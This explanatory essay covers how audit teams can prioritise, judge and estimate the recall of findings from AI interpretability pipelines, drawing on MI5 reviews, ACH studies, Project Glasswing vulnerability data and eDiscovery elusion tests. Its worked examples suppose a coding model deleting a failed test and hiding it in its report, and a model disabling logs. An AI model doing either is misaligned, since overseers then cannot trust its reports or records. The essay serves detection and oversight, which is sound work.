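Evidence from before the event gives some protection against hindsight. Saunders based his criticism of the Libya threshold partly on an official assessment from 2010, which had warned that young people in Manchester's Libyan community might be drawn to global extremism. An audit team could go further and test whether a missed finding was recognisable by returning it to its original batch and asking reviewers who don't know the outcome to rank the whole batch. If most rank it near the bottom, the original reviewer's decision was probably reasonable,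 and the team should look for a way to improve the evidence rather than blame the reviewer.

Studying only failures can also give a misleading picture of where staff are needed. Two of the 2017 attackers, Abedi and Khalid Masood, who attacked Westminster, were closed subjects, and Butt was the only active one. Those attacks alone could suggest that MI5 should move staff from active to closed subjects, but Anderson points out that active subjects were behind the overwhelming majority of the 20 Islamist plots the authorities had stopped in the previous four years.

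Suppose 18 of those 20 plots involved active subjects and the other two involved closed ones. Including the 2017 attacks, there would be 19 plots among about 3,000 active subjects and 4 among about 20,000 closed ones. An active subject would then be about 30 times as likely to be involved in a plot. The comparison is rough because people moved between the groups during those years.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction. MI5 discovered most of these plots because it was already investigating the plotters, so it would be less likely to notice a closed subject who planned an attack and then gave up. An audit team has the same bias if it estimates risk only from the findings it has confirmed.

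A visible failure can also lead people to treat every lead as urgent. Saunders warned MI5 and the police against this, because it would divert their limited resources from where they could make the most difference. If an audit team reacted to one missed formatting feature by sending every formatting feature to full review, it would probably miss something more serious elsewhere.

### Reopening closed cases

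After the attacks, MI5 and the police agreed on 126 recommendations, which they later combined into 104. Anderson (2019), in *2017 Terrorist Attacks MI5 and CTP Reviews Implementation Stock-Take*, found that they had completed 63% of these by January 2019 and were on schedule with another 22%. Several changes concerned closed subjects:

- MI5 no longer closed every subject automatically when it closed the investigation they belonged to. Staff had to check each one against set criteria.
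- A new system of categories recorded how much risk each closed subject might still pose.
- All new intelligence about closed subjects went to staff who assessed it like intelligence about a new threat. Previously, some of it could go unread.
- MI5 and the police increased their use of "tripwires", which are automatic triggers that warn them when a closed subject may be becoming dangerous again. The booking of a flight or the hire of a heavy vehicle could be one, if other intelligence made it significant.

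Improved data searches had already led MI5 to reopen some investigations. But the reforms also created more work, because staff have to assess each new lead. Anderson warned that this could take them away from the highest-priority investigations. If a trigger wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 closed subjects each month, staff would have 200 extra cases to check. By November 2021, there were more than 40,000 closed subjects, so the same error rate would produce more than 400 extra cases a month. At two hours per case, checking them would take about five full-time staff.

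A pilot scheme suggests that many such checks find little. In three areas, MI5 and the police shared information about recently closed, high-risk subjects with local councils and other public bodies, which added their own information. Only 10–20% of the people they assessed showed more than minimal changes in behaviour, which surprised the staff involved.

Nobody has shown that the reforms prevent attacks. Anderson notes that completed attacks are too rare to measure the effect with confidence, and that in 2019 there was still no authoritative assessment of the overall benefits or of what MI5 had given up to achieve them. Secrecy also makes outside evaluation harder. Anderson could describe the recommendations only in outline, and one section of a parliamentary report on the attacks is entirely redacted.

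Triggers are still a reasonable idea for an audit, because they are easy to test on old data. When reviewers reject a finding, they can record what would make them reconsider it. For example, they might reject a deception feature because it was active only while the model was writing spy fiction. If the feature later becomes active while the model is reporting the results of its own work, the pipeline can send the finding back to them. Before using a trigger, the team can run it on earlier transcripts to see how much extra work it would create.

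### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Once a reviewer has chosen a finding, they have to decide what it means. Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a method for comparing several explanations of the same evidence. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It aims to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It has eight steps:

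1. List all the plausible explanations, preferably with the help of colleagues.
2. List the evidence for and against them, including anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Mark whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation.
4. Revise the list of explanations, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
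5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if an important piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future evidence would change the conclusion.

Suppose a pipeline finds a feature that is active when a coding model deletes a test it has failed. The feature could represent concealment, or it could represent deleting files for any reason. The table lists some invented evidence, with percentages showing the estimated probability of each result under each explanation.

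| Evidence | Concealment | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active when the model deletes a failed test | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| The automated label, based only on such cases, is "hiding evidence" | Consistent (70%) | Consistent (70%) |
| The feature is active when a user asks the model to delete temporary files | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (80%) |
| The feature is inactive when the model leaves a failed test out of its report | Inconsistent (30%) | Consistent (90%) |
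| Suppressing the feature makes the model admit more often that it deleted a test | Consistent (60%) | Inconsistent (5%) |

The active feature and its label fit both explanations, so the reviewer ignores them, even though they may be why the finding looked alarming. Two of the remaining results count against concealment and one against deletion, so under ACH the reviewer favours deletion.

The percentages lead to a different conclusion, which is that the evidence favours neither explanation. If the feature represents deletion rather than concealment, the result for temporary files is four times as likely (80% compared with 20%) and the result for the incomplete report is three times as likely. Together they favour deletion by a factor of 12, but the suppression experiment favours concealment by the same factor (60% compared with 5%).

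The evidence as a whole should therefore leave the reviewer's estimate unchanged. If 10% of similar features had turned out to represent concealment, the chance that this one does would still be 10%. Without the suppression experiment, it would be less than 1%. Because the conclusion depends so heavily on that experiment, the reviewer should repeat it with new prompts and a random comparison before doing anything else.

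This calculation follows Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The percentages are guesses, and multiplying the factors assumes that the results are independent. If the same badly written prompts produced both results against concealment, together they should count for less than a factor of 12. ACH can also overcount related evidence, because it considers one piece at a time.

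### Does the method improve judgement?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training and were then asked to use the method. The others were trained only after the experiment and could work however they liked.

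All participants had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| Analysts who... | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
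| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was to the evidence | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the size of each tribe | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The last two rows leave out untrained analysts whose answers Dhami and colleagues could not classify. The training made analysts more careful about some things, but they were about as likely as untrained analysts to choose the correct tribe. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

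The neglect of tribe sizes matters particularly for audits, where the base rate is usually low. The Acanda tribe made up only 5% of the population, and the correct probability that the man belonged to it was 8%. If all four tribes had been the same size, the same evidence would have put that probability at about 35%, roughly the same as for the Conda tribe. A reviewer could similarly overrate a rare mechanism that fits the evidence well, and ACH has no step that prompts them to consider how rare it is.

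*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave in this experiment. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. They were also less coherent, meaning they more often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100%.

Supporters of ACH can object that the test was unfair. The analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience, and only 5 of the 25 judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as ACH requires. The puzzle also provided exact and reliable numbers, which analysts rarely have in practice.

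Other experiments answer some of these objections. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, and ACH still did not make people's probabilities more coherent. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. However, Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among those with no experience of analysis. If analysts often misapply a method after half a day of training, an audit team that can spare only half a day for training should expect to misapply it too.

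Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* also recommends ACH when analysts want to leave a record of what they considered and how they reached their conclusion. These experiments did not test that use. The record is useful in an audit because a second reviewer can challenge a single entry in the table. A team could therefore keep the table, add a row for the base rate and avoid choosing an explanation by counting the inconsistent results.

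### Averaging independent judgements

Combining several people's judgements has better support. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combined them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. In a 2020 experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, in which people played the role of analysts, similar steps greatly improved accuracy, while analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve it.

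Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose three reviewers estimate the chance that a finding is real at 40%, 60% and 80%, and it turns out to be real. A common way to measure the error is to square the distance from the truth, which gives 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, or about 0.19 on average. The average estimate is 60%, with an error of 0.16. In general:

error of the average = average error − variance of the estimates

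The variance, which measures how much the estimates differ, is about 0.03 here. If all three reviewers had said 60%, the variance would be zero and averaging would not help.

Averaging therefore helps most when reviewers make different mistakes. If each person's estimate is typically wrong by s and the correlation between any two people's errors is c, the typical error of the average of n estimates is:

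s × √(c + (1 − c) / n)

If s is 20 percentage points, the average of five reviewers' estimates has a typical error of about 9 points when their errors are independent and about 15 points when the correlation between them is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more reviewers could not reduce the error below 14 points. This is another reason for reviewers to work separately before they compare answers, although they may still share errors if they all read the same misleading label.

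Averaging also takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of 200 findings and 160 hours, three 15-minute first looks at every finding would take 150 hours and leave time for only five full reviews. It makes more sense to collect extra opinions on findings where the average could change what the team does, such as those close to the threshold for a full review.

An average can also hide an important minority view. If four reviewers put the chance that a finding is real at 10% and a fifth puts it at 95%, the average is 27%. The fifth reviewer may have noticed something the others missed, such as a line in the transcript where the model disables a log. Before using the average, the team should ask the reviewer with the highest estimate for their evidence, show it to the others and let them revise their estimates.

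## What happened when AI found software flaws faster than people could check them?

Security experts already work with an AI pipeline that produces findings much faster than they can review them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in their own software. Anthropic also uses Claude models to search open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes counts for this open-source work that are missing from its model audits, including how many findings people reviewed.

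### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The models produce candidates, which include every distinct crash or suspected flaw. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these candidates, judge whether each is real and how severe it is, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

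The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The later figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
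| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without independent triage | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms raised the share of candidates they had reviewed from 8% to 17%, but the number still unreviewed grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Over those 164 days, the models produced about 91 new candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

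Confirmed findings also piled up. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through their triage. The other 63% of reports were sent without independent triage. Some of the confirmed findings that went unreported were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had warned in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human review requirements.

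GitHub and Microsoft sent out far fewer reports in their own pilot. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

### What the 94.2% measures

The 94.2% is the pipeline's precision among the candidates the firms reviewed. These candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings. If we assume nothing about the other 31,590, anywhere from 16% to 99% of all candidates could be valid.

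In April, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Research on similar models had found that AI able to detect nearly every real bug also made convincing reports of flaws in code that developers had already fixed. The dashboard now gives an error rate for reviewed findings, but not for the unfiltered output.

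"Valid" findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which are real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to address, perhaps because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes too.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a real finding. In October, Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, described OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. One of the projects that joined was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, and the maintainers reviewed them all:

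- Five were vulnerabilities.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs.
- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The reports' precision was therefore 91% for bugs and 11% for vulnerabilities. These percentages may not apply to the whole programme, because experts had already examined curl unusually closely and the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Claude had also rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity.

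Claude's severity ratings looked less reliable in later reviews. Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings in 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

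Claude rated one flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The code alone doesn't show who has such credentials. An interpretability pipeline is similarly limited when it estimates h, the harm a mechanism could do, without knowing what tools and permissions the model will have after release. Someone who knows the deployment plans should check that estimate.

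A search with high precision can also miss flaws. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more problems in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days the security company AISLE found six vulnerabilities there. AISLE sells a competing product, so it had a reason to publicise the result.

### How a working demonstration shortens review

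Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company searched more than 50 of its code repositories with Mythos Preview. Models asked to find bugs tend to report some even when the code contains none, and many of their reports include hedges such as "possibly". Cloudflare still tunes its system to over-report so that it misses fewer real flaws, and relies on later stages to remove false reports.

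In one of these stages, a second agent with a different prompt tries to disprove each finding and cannot add findings of its own. Another stage merges findings with the same cause. For flaws in shared code, another agent checks whether an attacker could reach them from outside the system. Cloudflare considers this stage the most important. The company does not say how many findings each stage removes.

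Mythos Preview can also write a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the suspected flaw. The model runs it and, if the program fails, revises its theory and tries again. Cloudflare found that reviewers spent far less time deciding whether a finding was real when it came with a working proof of concept.

An automated test that takes little compute can make over-reporting worthwhile. Suppose a cautious search reports 100 candidates, 60 of them real, and a broader search reports 1,000, 90 of them real. At half an hour per candidate, reviewers would need 50 hours for the first list and 500 for the second. If the test passes 90% of real findings and 5% of false ones, it would cut the second list to 81 real findings and about 46 false ones, which reviewers could read in about 63 hours.

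The test can be very accurate for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The tool Address Sanitizer detects many of these errors while the program runs. Anthropic focused on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had found this way. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later built its own pipeline and found 271 security bugs with Mythos Preview for a single release. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that there had been fewer than 15 false positives in total.

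Most of those false positives occurred because the model had changed the test conditions, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing. The equivalent mistake in interpretability would be to steer a feature far beyond the strength it reaches in ordinary use and treat the resulting behaviour as evidence of what the model normally does. Pipelines could prevent this by recording each feature's normal range and rejecting tests that exceed it.

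Even a fair demonstration of a problem may not show that it is a vulnerability. The curl reports came with programs that reproduced the problems, but most of them were not vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, AI models often trigger unexpected behaviour with combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

A causal test on a model is less conclusive than a proof of concept, because a change in behaviour may have several explanations. No tool detects deception as decisively as AddressSanitizer detects a memory error. If the test in the example passed 30% of false findings instead of 5%, reviewers would need 177 hours instead of 63. A team without a strong test should therefore be more cautious about tuning its pipeline to over-report.

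Cloudflare uses a separate check for whether an attacker can reach a flaw, and found that models answer such questions better separately than together. Separate checks are also useful in audits. One test can establish whether a component affects behaviour, and another whether ordinary use ever activates it strongly enough to matter.

### When repair becomes the bottleneck

Mozilla's pipeline removed most false findings before they reached people, but the real ones still needed fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

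Mozilla saves some review time by not building a full exploit for every bug. If a crash shows a dangerous type of memory error, the team assumes an attacker could exploit it and gives it a high rating. This makes the team less likely to dismiss a serious bug. Auditors could likewise decide in advance that certain results, such as a confirmed mechanism for disabling logs, need action even without proof that they would lead to a disaster.

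Volunteer projects have fewer people to handle the work. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings, and the number without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to 4,458. The patched share will probably rise as maintainers work through recent reports.

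The bottleneck has therefore partly moved from review to repair, but review remains slow. Anthropic still calls human triage the limiting step in its programme. Stenberg (2026) estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, that assessing each issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem.

The reports have become more accurate, which has made maintainers' work harder. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but it takes longer to assess a correct report about a very unlikely problem, especially one that runs to hundreds of lines. Maintainers can't safely ignore these reports, because Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The vulnerability could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, although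 only under conditions that are very hard to arrange.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so more people can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, so the project still handles serious ones privately. Curl is also becoming stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, to avoid spending time on flaws that would not harm anyone.

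If an audit team's pipeline improved, the team could have the same problem with findings that are real but trivial, so it would need to set a minimum level of harm for a full review. Repair would constrain the audit itself less, because a confirmed finding can change the release decision before anyone knows how to fix the flaw.

### Committing to findings without revealing them

Anthropic can't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its claims. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem".

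Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger of hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Nobody has a practical way to work out the document from the string or to write a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic records the details of a finding in a document, including its location, severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it, and at first publishes only the document's hash. After the disclosure period, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed.

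The hash proves that the document existed when the hash became public, but not that the finding is real or that the date listed beside it is correct. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance, so outsiders need to save copies of the ledger as it grows.

Anthropic keeps every hash in the ledger, even if it later withdraws the finding, so mistakes can still be counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries. Not all of these are false alarms. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, and according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), editing a finding's details can also cause a withdrawal, because the new version gets a new hash.

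The ledger includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so about four fifths of the candidates have no entry. In an audit, an AI developer could go further by hashing every candidate, along with its evidence and rank, before review begins. If an incident later raised questions about a mechanism, the developer could reveal the entry for it, and outsiders could check whether the pipeline had found the mechanism and how highly it had ranked.

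Each document would also need a long random string, which the developer would keep secret until it revealed the finding. Without this string, an outsider could hash likely descriptions, such as "feature 4,012: deception", until one matched. The developer could still omit a finding before computing the hashes, so an independent auditor would have to watch the pipeline run or be able to repeat it.

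## How can an audit tell what it missed among the findings nobody read?

Published hashes help outsiders check an audit after an incident, but before then the audit team needs some idea of what it missed. Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 findings, and reviewers read the 1,000 that rank highest and confirm 150. The team knows that its precision among those 1,000 is 15%, but it doesn't know its recall, which depends on how many of the 9,000 unread findings are real. If none are, recall is 100%. If 90 are, it is 62.5%, and if 1,350 are, it is 10%.

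To put a useful upper limit on how many real findings it missed, the team has to read some of the findings outside the top 1,000 or make assumptions about them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no such limit can be obtained from only the items a filter selects. Their proof compares two worlds in which reviewers see the same results for every finding they read, but in one of them all the unread findings are real. A limit that is reliable in both worlds must therefore allow for 9,000 missed findings, however carefully the team reads the top 1,000.

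### Verification bias

Medical researchers have a similar problem when only patients who test positive get the more reliable examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. The resulting error, called verification bias, makes a test look better at detecting disease than it is and worse at ruling it out in healthy people, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

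An audit team can make the same mistake even if it reads some low-ranked findings. Suppose it adds a random 300 of the 9,000 unread findings and finds that 3 are real. If it pools the results, the ranking seems to have caught 150 of 153 real findings, or 98%. But each of the 300 represents 30 findings in the unread pile, so the best estimate is that the ranking missed 90 real findings and caught 150 of 240, or 62.5%. Pooling also underestimates the share of false findings that the ranking screened out, giving 26% when the correct estimate is 91%.

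Retraining the ranking on reviewed findings can make its blind spots permanent, just as a few unlucky early reviews could stop a team from ever reading another sabotage finding. The ranking's precision may even improve, because it gets better at finding the kinds of problem that reviewers already confirm. Training it on randomly chosen findings, as the IRS does with tax returns, keeps the blind spots from becoming permanent.

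### Reading a random sample of the rest

Suppose the team reads 300 of the 9,000 unread findings, chosen at random, and none is real. If a share q of the unread findings were real, the chance of this result would be about:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

The chance that the sample contains no real findings falls to 5% when q, the share of unread findings that are real, is about 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unread findings are real, which still allows about 90 of them. In general, the upper limit on q after a sample with no real findings is about 3 divided by the sample size. One real finding in the sample would raise the limit from about 90 unread findings to about 140, and three would raise it to about 230.

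This is more reassuring if the team has already confirmed many real findings. With 150 confirmed and at most 90 missed, recall is at least 62.5%, but with only 10 confirmed, it could be as low as 10%. To show that it had missed no more than five, the team would need to read about 3,500 of the 9,000 without finding a real one. To rule out even one, it would need to read 95% of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better without extra assumptions, even if it chooses each item based on what reviewers have found so far.

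The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every real finding they read. If they recognise at least 70%, the limit rises from about 90 to about 130 (90 / 0.7). Planted cases can give a rough estimate of this percentage. At 15 minutes each, 300 first looks would take 75 hours, nearly half of the 160 hours in the earlier examples. A sample of 59 would take about 15 hours, but if it contained no real findings, it would only show that at most 5% of the pile (450 findings) is real.

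### Sampling some groups more heavily

A team can often get a better estimate from the same number of reviews by dividing the unread findings into groups and sampling some more heavily. This is stratified sampling. To keep the estimate fair, each real finding in the sample counts for more if it had a lower chance of selection:

estimated number of real findings = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the real findings in the sample

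Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 unread findings narrowly missed the cut-off, and 80 of those are real. The other 8,000 ranked lower and contain only 10 real ones. The team reads 200 of the near misses and 100 of the rest, chosen at random. Each near miss had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so each real one found counts as 5. Each of the others had a 1 in 80 chance, so each real one found counts as 80. The resulting estimate of the total has a typical error of about 33 findings, compared with about 51 for a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need to be more than twice as large to match that.

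The improvement depends on the ranking being roughly right. A single real finding among the 100 sampled low-ranked ones would add 80 to the estimate, and if none were real, that group could still contain up to about 240. A team that distrusts its ranking should move more of the sample to the low-ranked findings, where an unfamiliar kind of deception could easily end up. It must also sample every group, because no weighting can make up for findings that had no chance of selection.

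### What lawyers learned from checking discarded documents

Lawyers have used samples like these for years. In many lawsuits, each side must give the other its relevant documents, which may be scattered among millions of irrelevant ones. In technology-assisted review, software learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance. To check the result, lawyers often run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of all unread documents that are relevant.

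In 2011, Grossman and Cormack found that two technology-assisted methods were more effective than having people read everything. They used a collection of 569,034 emails, of which typically fewer than 1% were relevant to a given request. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, report results on the same collection ranging from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision.

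An elusion test checks the software's discards but not the documents that people read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the difference with an invented case, in which lawyers sample all three groups of documents:

| What happened to the documents | Number | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
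| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test assumes reviewers were always right, so it gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who usually benefit from stricter checks.

In 2026, the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a study of 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An elusion test put recall at 100%, but when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection, the estimate was 64%. By the expert's standard, the software had passed 97.2% of the relevant documents to reviewers, although it did so by passing on about three quarters of the collection. Most of the loss came when the reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant.

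Redgrave also tested a generative AI tool, which had 88% recall. Cormack and Grossman point out that this figure left out the human review that reduced the older software's recall to 64%. With the same human review, the AI tool's recall would have been 59.5%. Cormack and Grossman developed a competing method, but this criticism doesn't depend on that method. They also warn against treating the expert as infallible, since the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had accepted.

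An audit team should sample the findings that reviewers rejected as well as those nobody read, and hide which ones come from the unread pile. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied experienced barristers in an Irish case with more than 300 million documents. When the original reviewers did the elusion test, which checks a sample of unread documents for relevant ones, it gave a higher recall than a fuller test in five of six categories, including one where the figures were 91% and 59%. The researchers think people are less willing to call a document relevant in an elusion sample because each relevant document lowers the recall they can report. For one vaguely defined category, elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%, because reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything.

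Reviewers' standards also drifted apart during the work. In one group of four, a barrister was still marking at least 98% of documents relevant when a colleague reviewing similar batches had dropped below 10%. Giving each reviewer 10% of a partner's documents revealed such differences quickly but didn't prevent them.

Some courts no longer accept an elusion test as the only check. In April 2025, the judge in a US case about insulin prices ordered a defendant to sample the full set of documents instead. Judges may apply the same standards to generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling that treated LinkedIn's use of a generative AI tool as ordinary technology-assisted review.

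The main argument for elusion tests is that they require less review. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* notes that when relevant documents are very rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be large to contain enough of them. The law firm Sidley describes a 2024 dispute in which the plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted samples with 98% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, while OpenAI proposed 95% and 5 points. The usual formula gives sample sizes of about 3,400 and 385 documents, respectively.

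### Why repeating the test until it passes is misleading

Some legal teams review documents until they seem to have run out of relevant ones, then sample the rest. If the sample contains a relevant document, they resume reviewing and sample again later. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that repeating the test until it passes makes the final result too optimistic, because the process tends to stop when a sample happens to contain no relevant documents.

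If 1% of unread findings are real, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them 37% of the time. A team that keeps drawing new samples has about a 90% chance of getting one with no real findings within five attempts, even if the set of unread findings has barely changed. An audit team should decide in advance how many samples it will draw and report all of them. If it uses a sample to improve the ranking, it needs a fresh sample to test the new ranking.

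Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the problem. Before the main review, a separate team reads a random sample until it has found a set number of relevant documents. The main reviewers then work through the collection until they have reached a fixed number of those documents. If the sample contains 30 relevant documents, they can stop after reaching 28 and be 95% confident of at least 80% recall. If it contains only 14, they must reach all 14, which can mean reading far more of the collection. In one of the paper's simulations, the largest amount of reviewing needed with 14 documents was 14 times the largest amount needed with 30.

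Many audits wouldn't have enough reviewer time to do this. If 1% of findings are real, a team would have to read about 1,400 at random to find 14 real ones.

### Comparing independent pipelines

Auditors can also estimate what they missed by running two pipelines and checking how much their results overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of fish populations. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many fish in a later catch have marks.

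Suppose one pipeline finds 40 real mechanisms and another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second pipeline found half of the first one's mechanisms. If it also found half of all the mechanisms in the model, there must be 60:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the pipelines found 50 different mechanisms, so they probably missed about 10 others. A sample of unread findings can't provide this estimate, because it includes only mechanisms that at least one pipeline reported.

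Estimating the total number of mechanisms from the overlap between two pipelines' lists usually gives too low a number, because the pipelines tend to miss the same things. Suppose a model has 50 easy mechanisms, each with a 70% chance of appearing on either list, and 50 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each pipeline finds 40, and 25 are on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, when the true number is 100. The two lists together contain 55 mechanisms, so the team would think it had missed 9 when it had missed 45. If neither pipeline could find the hard mechanisms, the overlap would provide no evidence that they exist.

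Pipelines that use the same autoencoder or language model are especially likely to share blind spots. Methods that search in different ways can complement each other. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in a range of scenarios. With the transcripts, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

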